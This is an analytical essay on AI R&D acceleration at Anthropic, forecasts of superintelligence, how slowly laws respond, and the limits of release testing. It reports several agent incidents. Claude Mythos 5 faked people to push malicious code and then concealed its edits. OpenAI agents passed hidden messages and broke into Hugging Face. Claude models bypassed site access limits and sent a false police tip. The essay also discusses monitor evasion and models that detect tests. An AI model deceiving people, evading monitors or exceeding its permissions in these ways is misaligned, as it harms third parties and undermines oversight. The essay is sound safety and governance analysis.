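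The best candidate for a leap is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic scores its models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had risen along a nearly straight line, by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line. Dividing the distance above the line by the line's yearly slope gives the size of the jump in years of earlier progress:

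$$\frac{5.8\ \text{points}}{13.6\ \text{points per year}} \approx 0.43\ \text{years}$$

So Anthropic got a model as capable as Mythos Preview in April, about five months earlier than it could have expected. By the same measure, the 2007 jump in chess programs was equal to more than five years of progress. To match it, Mythos Preview would have had to score 68 points above the trend line.

A model that scores above the old trend line could also mark the start of a steeper trend. Anthropic tested this by fitting separate straight lines to its scores before and after a chosen model. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The larger figure depends on about two months of releases, so it is very weak evidence about a lasting trend. Claude Opus 4.7,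 which Anthropic announced nine days after the more capable Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old line. At that stage, a one-off gain explained the public scores about as well as a lasting acceleration did.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Better evidence came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had invited the non-profit to examine its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026)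 point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that during those weeks Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down.

METR estimated that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but METR's other analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

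The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', which would make the wider comparison misleading. METR describes both explanations but doesn't choose between them.

METR also guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

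Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it. For outsiders, the case that progress is faster is stronger than the case that AI caused it, because the published scores give some support to the first claim, while Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

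*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but that this explanation no longer fits once the scores of unreleased models are included. A LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. On that reading, part of METR's 1.9 is a one-off gain, but progress has still become faster.

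This gives some support to proposals to make companies report on their internal research. A regulator who relied on public releases could have gone most of 2026 without knowing whether the pace had changed.

### How much faster the researchers are working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

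Cotra starts from the fact that AI improves both because developers use more computing power for training and because they find better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Multiplying the two gives "effective compute", so their growth rates add. If each normally provides half of progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2. If methods normally provide two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

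Next, researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to have them. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter about equally, and combines them with a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

$$\text{rate of new methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}$$

If computing power for experiments doesn't also speed up, labour has to be four times as fast to find new methods twice as quickly, and nine times as fast to find them three times as quickly.

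Finally, researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose each year's worth of progress at the old pace makes the next year's worth take twice as much labour, and hiring normally doubles the workforce each year to compensate. At twice the old pace, the labour required quadruples each year while the workforce still only doubles. The speed-up from AI then has to double every year just to keep progress at its new pace, so a fivefold speed-up at the start of the year has to be tenfold by the end. (These are invented numbers, but they show why Cotra's estimate for today, about tenfold, is above her starting range.)

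Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that researchers get ten days' work done in one day. Giving each researcher nine new colleagues would achieve much less, because people have to explain things to one another and wait for one another's results.

Cotra's assumptions about labour and computing power matter a lot. The table shows how much faster labour would have to be under different assumptions, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The last two rows use a standard generalisation of her formula, with elasticities of substitution of 2 and 0.5.

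| How labour and computing power combine | Methods improve 2x as fast | Methods improve 3x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| They matter equally, as Cotra assumes | 4x | 9x |
| Labour counts for 55%, computing power for 45% | 3.5x | 7.4x |
| Each can easily replace the other | 3.3x | 6.1x |
| Each is nearly useless without the other | No speed-up is enough | No speed-up is enough |

The last row assumes that researchers could do almost nothing with extra time unless they also had extra computing power. If so, AI labour could not have doubled the rate of new methods. Either that assumption is wrong, or something other than AI labour caused much of the acceleration.

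The estimate of how much faster labour has become depends as much on the size of the acceleration as on the formula. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, its speed-up is about 1.7 times, and Cotra's method then implies that labour is four to six times as fast. If we start instead from METR's figure of 1.4 times for all developers and again attribute 80% to AI, labour has to be only two to three times as fast. All of these figures would be higher if ideas were getting harder to find.

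Some direct evidence about labour comes from Anthropic's staff, who say informally that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But people are bad at judging their own productivity. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Anthropic's staff have far more practice with much better AI, so they are probably right that it makes them more productive, but they could easily be wrong about how much.

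Anthropic's output of code gives a lower estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI gave no help with the other half. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, each researcher would then get √8, or about 2.8, times as much done. The figure barely changes if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other.

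They must be at least partly substitutable, because otherwise researchers would have had no use for more than twice as much code. But AI may write longer code for the same job, and people may ask it for things they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves, such as a web page for watching an experiment run. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's, the speed-up is closer to two. Kwa's central guess, after allowing for such problems, is about 2.5.

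This makes the tenfold figure for October look rather high but doesn't contradict it, because Kwa left out help with thinking, reading and planning, and Anthropic's models have improved since the spring. Kwa also calculates that labour 3.5 times as fast would double the pace of AI research. His number is lower than Cotra's mostly because he applies the formula to AI research as a whole, without separating out the growth of training compute or allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

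### Faster at what?

AI progress had already accelerated before AI did much AI research. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete with a given success rate, began growing 40% faster that October. Progress sped up around the time companies started training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering.

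METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the new doubling comes on top of most of that earlier acceleration. The earlier acceleration also shows that people can nearly double the pace with a new approach to training, without a feedback loop. Such a speedup might fade once developers have made the most of the new approach, while one that comes from AI doing research could lead to further speedups.

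Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well the curve predicted the later data, and repeated the test as more data came in. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

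Those three measures depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do better. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. METR's finding also mainly concerns tasks with clear answers. The pace of progress may have doubled in the areas where it is easiest to measure and increased much less elsewhere.

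Some of the most important parts of AI research are hard to measure. For example, in the test of open-ended research that Kapoor and colleagues described, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers.

METR's finding is compatible with this if AI is speeding up research mainly by doing the engineering. A researcher with a good idea can now have working code the same afternoon and start the experiment that night, even if the AI would never have had the idea. Anthropic similarly described the help it was getting in April as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". The pace could double this way while people still chose every research direction. But it could not keep increasing for long, because people would eventually spend nearly all their time choosing directions and waiting for results.

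### Whether the loop grows or fades

Chan and colleagues' averages point to a feedback loop that grows, but the plausible ranges include one that fades. Suppose the first doubling in AI software quality takes five months. If each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the first ten take less than two years, but if each takes 20% longer, they take almost eleven years. AI is helping to improve AI in both cases, and measurements of the first couple of doublings would look much the same.

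Tom Davidson of Forethought has built a simple model of the growing version of the loop. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the model reaches superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep the loop going. People disagree about whether it can, so the model is more useful for estimating how fast a self-sustaining loop would be than for predicting whether there will be one.

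The present pace is some evidence about the loop. If Cotra is right that ideas get harder to find, a fixed amount of help from AI raises the pace only for a while, and AI's help has to keep growing for progress to stay at twice its old rate. So if a company kept up the doubled pace for another two years, that would show that each generation of AI helps considerably more than the last, even if the pace never rose again.

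Progress can also accelerate without a self-sustaining loop, because companies keep buying more chips. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year. In his example, computing power grows eightfold over two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive, which makes AI research about five times as fast. That gain would shrink somewhat as ideas get harder to find. So someone who expects the loop to fade can still expect a few years of very fast progress, until companies run short of money, electricity or chips.

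Lifland and colleagues think the present pace may be fast enough to produce a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 or 2028. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. One of their calculations gives July or September 2027 even if the pace never rises above its current level, with the month depending on how they treat uncertainty about the inputs. Extending the trend in self-reported productivity gives mid-2028. All the forecasters in the group now think it will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

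METR's assessment was the biggest reason for their change of mind, and several of their calculations start from its estimate, so agreement between those calculations isn't independent evidence. Their own model hadn't predicted the result either. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive version gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Keeping only the model runs that match METR's estimate gives a median date of February 2027, and also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May moves the date later. Since the model gave the November 2026 result such a low probability, it may not be a very good guide to February 2027.

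### The trouble with measuring capability

The discussion so far has assumed that each point on a capabilities index represents the same amount of progress. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects that no scale of AI capability has equal units. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30, but nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 on a capabilities index is the same increase in capability as going from 140 to 150. If it isn't, a finding that AI is progressing "twice as fast" may only reflect how the index is scaled.

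The Epoch index, of which AECI is a version, estimates a model's capability, $C_m$, from its scores on benchmarks of different difficulty, $D_b$:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\alpha_b$ is how sharply a benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that converts the gap between capability and difficulty into a percentage. When $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50% is level with it, and one that scores 88% is two units above it. Going from 50% to 88% therefore counts as twice as much progress as going from 27% to 50%. This follows from the shape of the curve, which Epoch AI chose because it is the usual one for this kind of model.

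Changing the curve would make only a modest difference overall. Lewis is more worried about the benchmarks, because people design new ones to distinguish between the models that exist at the time. If newer benchmarks spread out small differences between models more than older ones did, scores could rise steadily while capability growth slowed, and the opposite could also happen. The formula can correct for this only if the same S-shaped curve fits every benchmark, which Lewis doubts.

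METR's time horizon is measured in hours, which are easy to understand, but equal increases in hours may not be equal increases in capability. Lewis points out that if they were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before Opus 4.5. The same models appear to improve steadily on Epoch's index and exponentially on METR's time horizon. METR also has difficulties with measurement, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

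Revenue is measured in equal units, but it doesn't measure capability directly. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times so far in 2026. This combined rate can rise even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's growth speeds up, because OpenAI has been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, and Anthropic's share of the total keeps rising.

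An index that follows the best model from any company could speed up even if no company has accelerated, because a company that improves quickly can overtake one that improves slowly. Combined revenue can speed up in a similar way. Suppose one company earns $90 million and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows by a factor of 3.7 in the first year and 4.9 in the second, although neither company has accelerated. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it compares Anthropic's models only with each other.

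Lewis's objection mainly undermines ratios such as 1.9 and calculations based on them, including Cotra's. It applies much less to dates. If the first model that can find a serious flaw in a bank's software appears in March, and the first that can break into the bank without help appears in September, people have six months to prepare, however capability is measured. Regulators and safety researchers mostly need to know about intervals like this, so a record of when models first passed specific, well-chosen tests would often be more useful to them than a better index.

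The estimated size of the Mythos jump is also partly robust to uneven units on the AECI scale. If units near the top represented twice as much capability as those lower down, Mythos Preview would have been about ten months early instead of five, which is still far less than five years.

### How far apart the forecasters are

METR's assessment changed many forecasts. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Mowshowitz already expected rapid acceleration and changed his mind less. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, which is a more demanding milestone than a superhuman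 AI researcher, so his view may not be far from Mowshowitz's.

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. He gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, while Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, gives it more than 50%. Their estimates differ mainly because they disagree about whether better software can keep the feedback loop going by itself. Erdil describes a scenario where the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but AI keeps finding much more efficient ways to use them, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

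Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably do all AI research by the end of 2027 and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He also expects faster research to reduce AI's need for data fairly quickly, so Erdil's fixed supply would matter much less. Neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil can settle this with the evidence so far, because AI has not yet done all of the research.

Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil both thought the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge. Whether that difference affects someone's choice of what to work on depends on the projects. Suppose one project helps only if there is an intelligence explosion before 2029, and another helps only if there isn't. At Kokotajlo's odds, the first is the better choice if it would do at least as much good in its scenario as the second would in the other. At Erdil's odds, it would have to do more than four times as much good.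 If it would do ten times as much, it is the better choice at either man's odds, and if it would do only half as much, it probably isn't at either's.

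## Do warnings come early, and do rules follow in time?

People can learn from weaker AI systems only if those systems fail in ways that somebody will notice. In 2022 Shlegeris expected such failures. A critic replied that even in a gradual takeoff, the risk of AI taking over would never look much more obvious than it did then.

The critic reasoned that customers complain only about faults they can see, so developers fix those and leave the hidden ones. Fixing a visible fault can even add a hidden one. In the critic's example, Facebook responded to complaints about misinformation by promoting official versions of events. When an official version was wrong, users could hardly tell, because most other official sources agreed with it.

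Shlegeris expected everyday use and small accidents to reveal the danger. He also said that many people had become more worried about AI over the previous five years because they had seen it do impressive things. They would never have called such things impossible, but seeing them happen was more persuasive than knowing they could.

### Four incidents from 2026

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The target was a simulated network, but the models had access to the real internet, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that models took against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a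 real maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour. They were relying on general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the exercise itself. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

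OpenAI missed a warning before the attack on Hugging Face, which helped change Amodei's mind about pacing. During training, OpenAI's agents had found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, neither of which they were supposed to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw some of this in late May, about six weeks before the attack. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who handled it didn't realise that agents had been communicating, so staff repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to exchange messages.

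After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After an alert of the most severe kind, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

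Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in its own records and found three cases where Claude had got into real outside systems, after a configuration error connected a supposedly offline test to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. By then Anthropic had built Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, so any lesson from the January model was late for both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

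The last and least dangerous incident involved one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked the tip as spam and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them.

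Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published that week, describes similar behaviour on other real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal impact. It is changing its training in response. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

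| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside system | January | August | About seven months |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19 July | Nine days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | 18 July | By 7 October | Up to 81 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people | From 25 July | 28 July | Three days |

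The two incidents that set off a security alarm came to light within nine days. The other two may have taken months.

### Hidden faults and unread ones

The critic's prediction has been wrong so far. The danger looks far more obvious than it did in 2022, and it became obvious before any of these incidents caused serious harm. Shlegeris was right that accidents would get people's attention. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and stopped some of its training because of it.

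But customers, the main subject of the critic's argument, had little to do with it. All four incidents happened during tests or other internal work, and the three most serious involved models running without their usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. If a model did this in one in a thousand internal runs, customers might see it in fewer than one in a hundred thousand. Commercial pressure alone would probably not have exposed the fault.

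OpenAI also found something close to the process the critic described. During one training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed systems unrelated to their task. This sometimes helped them score well, so training reinforced it, and anyone looking only at the scores would have thought the model was simply improving.

Even so, the agents wrote down what they were doing, often in plain words, so most of these faults could have been found by reading their notes. OpenAI already had monitors for this but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Faults like these are much easier to deal with than hidden ones, because a company only has to pay for the monitoring and act on what it finds.

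A careless fix could turn visible misbehavior into hidden misbehavior. If a company trains its model not to do anything the monitor flags, the model may learn to stop misbehaving, or it may just learn to stop writing about it. The number of alerts falls to zero in both cases. The critic's argument about customers therefore applies to monitors too.

The Mythos 5 incident shows that transcripts can mislead even the people who read them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models. Because someone reading the transcripts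 might conclude that the model was merely confused, the researchers recommend treating this kind of misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model says about being in a simulation.

Newer models have behaved better, but nobody is sure why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness that they are being tested. Suppose an old model attacks in 40% of runs and a new one in 10%. If the new model recognises the test in three-quarters of its runs and never attacks in those, it attacks in 40% of the rest, the same rate as the old model. To settle the question, researchers need tests that newer models don't recognise, and those get harder to build as models improve.

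After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search for missed incidents to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious. A search that caught only half of such cases would have had about a 6% chance of catching all four, so this one probably catches more than half. But this evidence applies only to break-ins resembling the known ones, which may be the easiest to find.

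Three organisations found much the same fault in different models, so the incidents seem to have taught people something that applies beyond a single model. Anthropic says most of the behaviour in its October report came from "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, though it sometimes broke them even when it had what it needed. On OpenAI's hacking test, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among the 198, out of 898, that its models had never solved before the incident. OpenAI is now rewarding its models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and AISI is checking that its tasks have a legitimate solution.

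This is the kind of learning that Barnett hoped for, and the Mythos 5 incident resembles Kulveit's tripwires. A model tried to deceive people, did it badly, and gave researchers a case to study. But they found it on the live internet, and would much rather have found it in a test built for the purpose. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

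### How long a law takes

OpenAI published its new safeguards 38 days after its security alert, and AISI announced its changes within about a week. Legislatures took longer to pass three state laws on the largest AI developers.

California was the quickest. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after its introduction. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Counting from that first bill, California took almost 23 months.

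Legislators introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction. The Paypers, a financial news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident.

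Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. But the audits don't begin until 2028, about 18 months after the bill was signed.

The California and New York laws were signed before any of the four incidents happened, so these periods cover only the time needed to pass a bill and put it into force. A law written in response to an incident would take longer, because someone would first have to discover the incident, work out what it means and persuade legislators that it matters.

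Governments can also act without a legislature. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), published the day after Anthropic's October disclosure, reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive to AI companies to secure their systems. Such a directive can be useful when companies already know what to do, but it is a poor substitute for a law that sets up inspections, penalties and funding.

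### What models gain while a law is on its way

Suppose 18 months pass between a warning sign and a rule taking effect. If AI improves at the old rate, models gain 1.5 years of progress in that time. At 1.9 times the old rate, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic over the past year, they gain 2.85 years.

Now suppose the speed also doubles every six months. Models improve at 1.9 times the old rate for the first six months, 3.8 times for the next six, and 7.6 times for the last six:

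$$0.5 \times (1.9 + 3.8 + 7.6) = 6.65\ \text{years}$$

When the law then came into force, models would be 6.65 years of progress at the old rate ahead of those that gave the warning, or about 9.6 years if the speed rose smoothly instead of in steps. Nobody has shown that progress will speed up like this, and Lewis's doubts about whether capability scales have equal units apply to all these numbers. But the comparison between the cases doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

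Halving the response time halves what models gain in that time if progress is steady, but reduces it by much more than half if progress is accelerating. Cutting the response time from 18 months to nine reduces the gain from 6.65 years to 1.9, because it removes the months of fastest progress. The last six months account for 3.8 of the 6.65 years.

This makes some unglamorous governance work look valuable, such as preparing for a law before it passes. New York's law takes effect about a year after it was signed. Companies need some of that time to prepare, and the state needs it to set up an office and hire people who understand AI. Doing that work before the bill passed might have brought the date forward by several months. In a fast takeoff, those months could matter more than a stronger penalty or a better definition.

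Delays in noticing faults matter for the same reason. The 18 months in the example start when people see a warning sign. If they take another seven months to find it, as Anthropic did with the January incident, models gain the equivalent of about four years of progress at today's pace instead of 2.85. An engineer who builds better monitoring can therefore shorten the response time as much as a lobbyist who gets a bill through committee early.

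A law that named particular tests for today's models could be useless after 6.65 years of progress. SB 53 instead leaves each company to write its own safety framework, which the company can update when its models change. That keeps the law from going out of date, but it lets the companies that the law is supposed to restrain decide much of the content.

### Rules that are ready before the event

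The delay is much shorter if the rule already exists and an event triggers it. Under New York's law, a company will have 72 hours to report a critical incident. At 1.9 times the old rate, models make less progress in that time than they used to make in six days. The 22 months the law took don't matter as long as it was in place before the incident.

Other rules can work in the same way. Amodei's proposed waiting period would start whenever a company finished training a significantly more capable model. Chan and colleagues' arrangements for pausing research in data centres would start in an emergency, and the safeguards in a responsible scaling policy start at a set level of ability. Illinois's audits, however, are annual. Between audits, a company's models could improve as much as they would have in 1.9 years at the old rate, and the auditor would have no reason to come back early.

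A rule triggered by an event depends on somebody noticing the event. California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline differ by only 12 days, while the January incident went unnoticed for seven months. For incidents like that one, stricter monitoring requirements would help more than a shorter deadline.

Whoever writes the rule also has to foresee which events it should cover. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also counts a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour and requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The false police tip would almost certainly not qualify. Lawyers could argue either way about the agents that got around OpenAI's controls, since they were taking a test of hacking, not of deception.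 If a legal definition requires injuries, regulators may never hear about the harmless failures that give the earliest warnings. A broader definition would bring in many trivial reports, but that seems much better than learning about a fault from the first accident that hurts someone.

Someone must also decide whether the event has happened. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets when its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research and AI is plausibly the cause. In November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's assessment and the policy, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. She considers METR's assessment much bigger news about AI risk than the Hugging Face attack, although it didn't involve any failure or harm to anyone's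 systems.

METR's central estimate was about a doubling, but plausible values lay on both sides, so a careful person could defend either answer. A company that has to slow down or spend more once it crosses a line has a reason to wait for better evidence, and at twice the old pace, three months of waiting allows as much progress as six months did before. An outside body with access to the company's records could make the decision instead. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to reach its estimate, so such a body would have to start working there before the company got near the line.

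## Can testing at release catch the danger?

Most AI companies' safety policies depend on testing a model before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry group, describes the usual procedure, which has four steps:

1. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, meaning a level of that ability that would be intolerable without extra safeguards.
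3. It tests whether a new model has reached the threshold.
4. If so, it adds safeguards or withholds the model.

For example, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a broad goal. After early tests of its Astra model, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, so the company tested its safeguards and security more heavily.

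Developers can start with a quick test, comparing the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model they already consider safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, they can stop there. Otherwise they look for an obstacle, such as a lack of laboratory skill, that would still prevent an untrained person from making a weapon with the model's help. If they can't find one, they may ask novices to work through a harmless version of the whole task, some with the model and some without it.

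All this is easier when progress is slow. People have to think of a dangerous ability before a model acquires it, and set the threshold low enough that safeguards will be ready in time. They also have to finish testing while the model is still among the strongest. If a trial with novices takes three months, models improve in that time by almost as much as they used to in six, on METR's estimate for Anthropic. Comparing a model with its predecessors also stops helping, because a model that is stronger than all of them can't pass by being weaker than one. Finally, testing at release works only if withholding a model prevents the harm, which it may not do if the company keeps using the model itself.

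### Running out of tests

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. With so few long tasks, one extra success or failure can change the result considerably, so METR could tell that the model was very capable but couldn't measure how capable.

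In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model had made poor choices on a more open-ended task. Anthropic supplied a little of the evidence for that assessment. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests itself during ten business days of access. As its own tests became too easy to find the models' limits, METR had to depend more on the company it was assessing.

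Anthropic had the same difficulty when it argued, in its February 2026 risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its autonomy tests were already too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all say a model can't do their job, as many as one in six of their colleagues might disagree. Anthropic also counted a missing answer as a "no".

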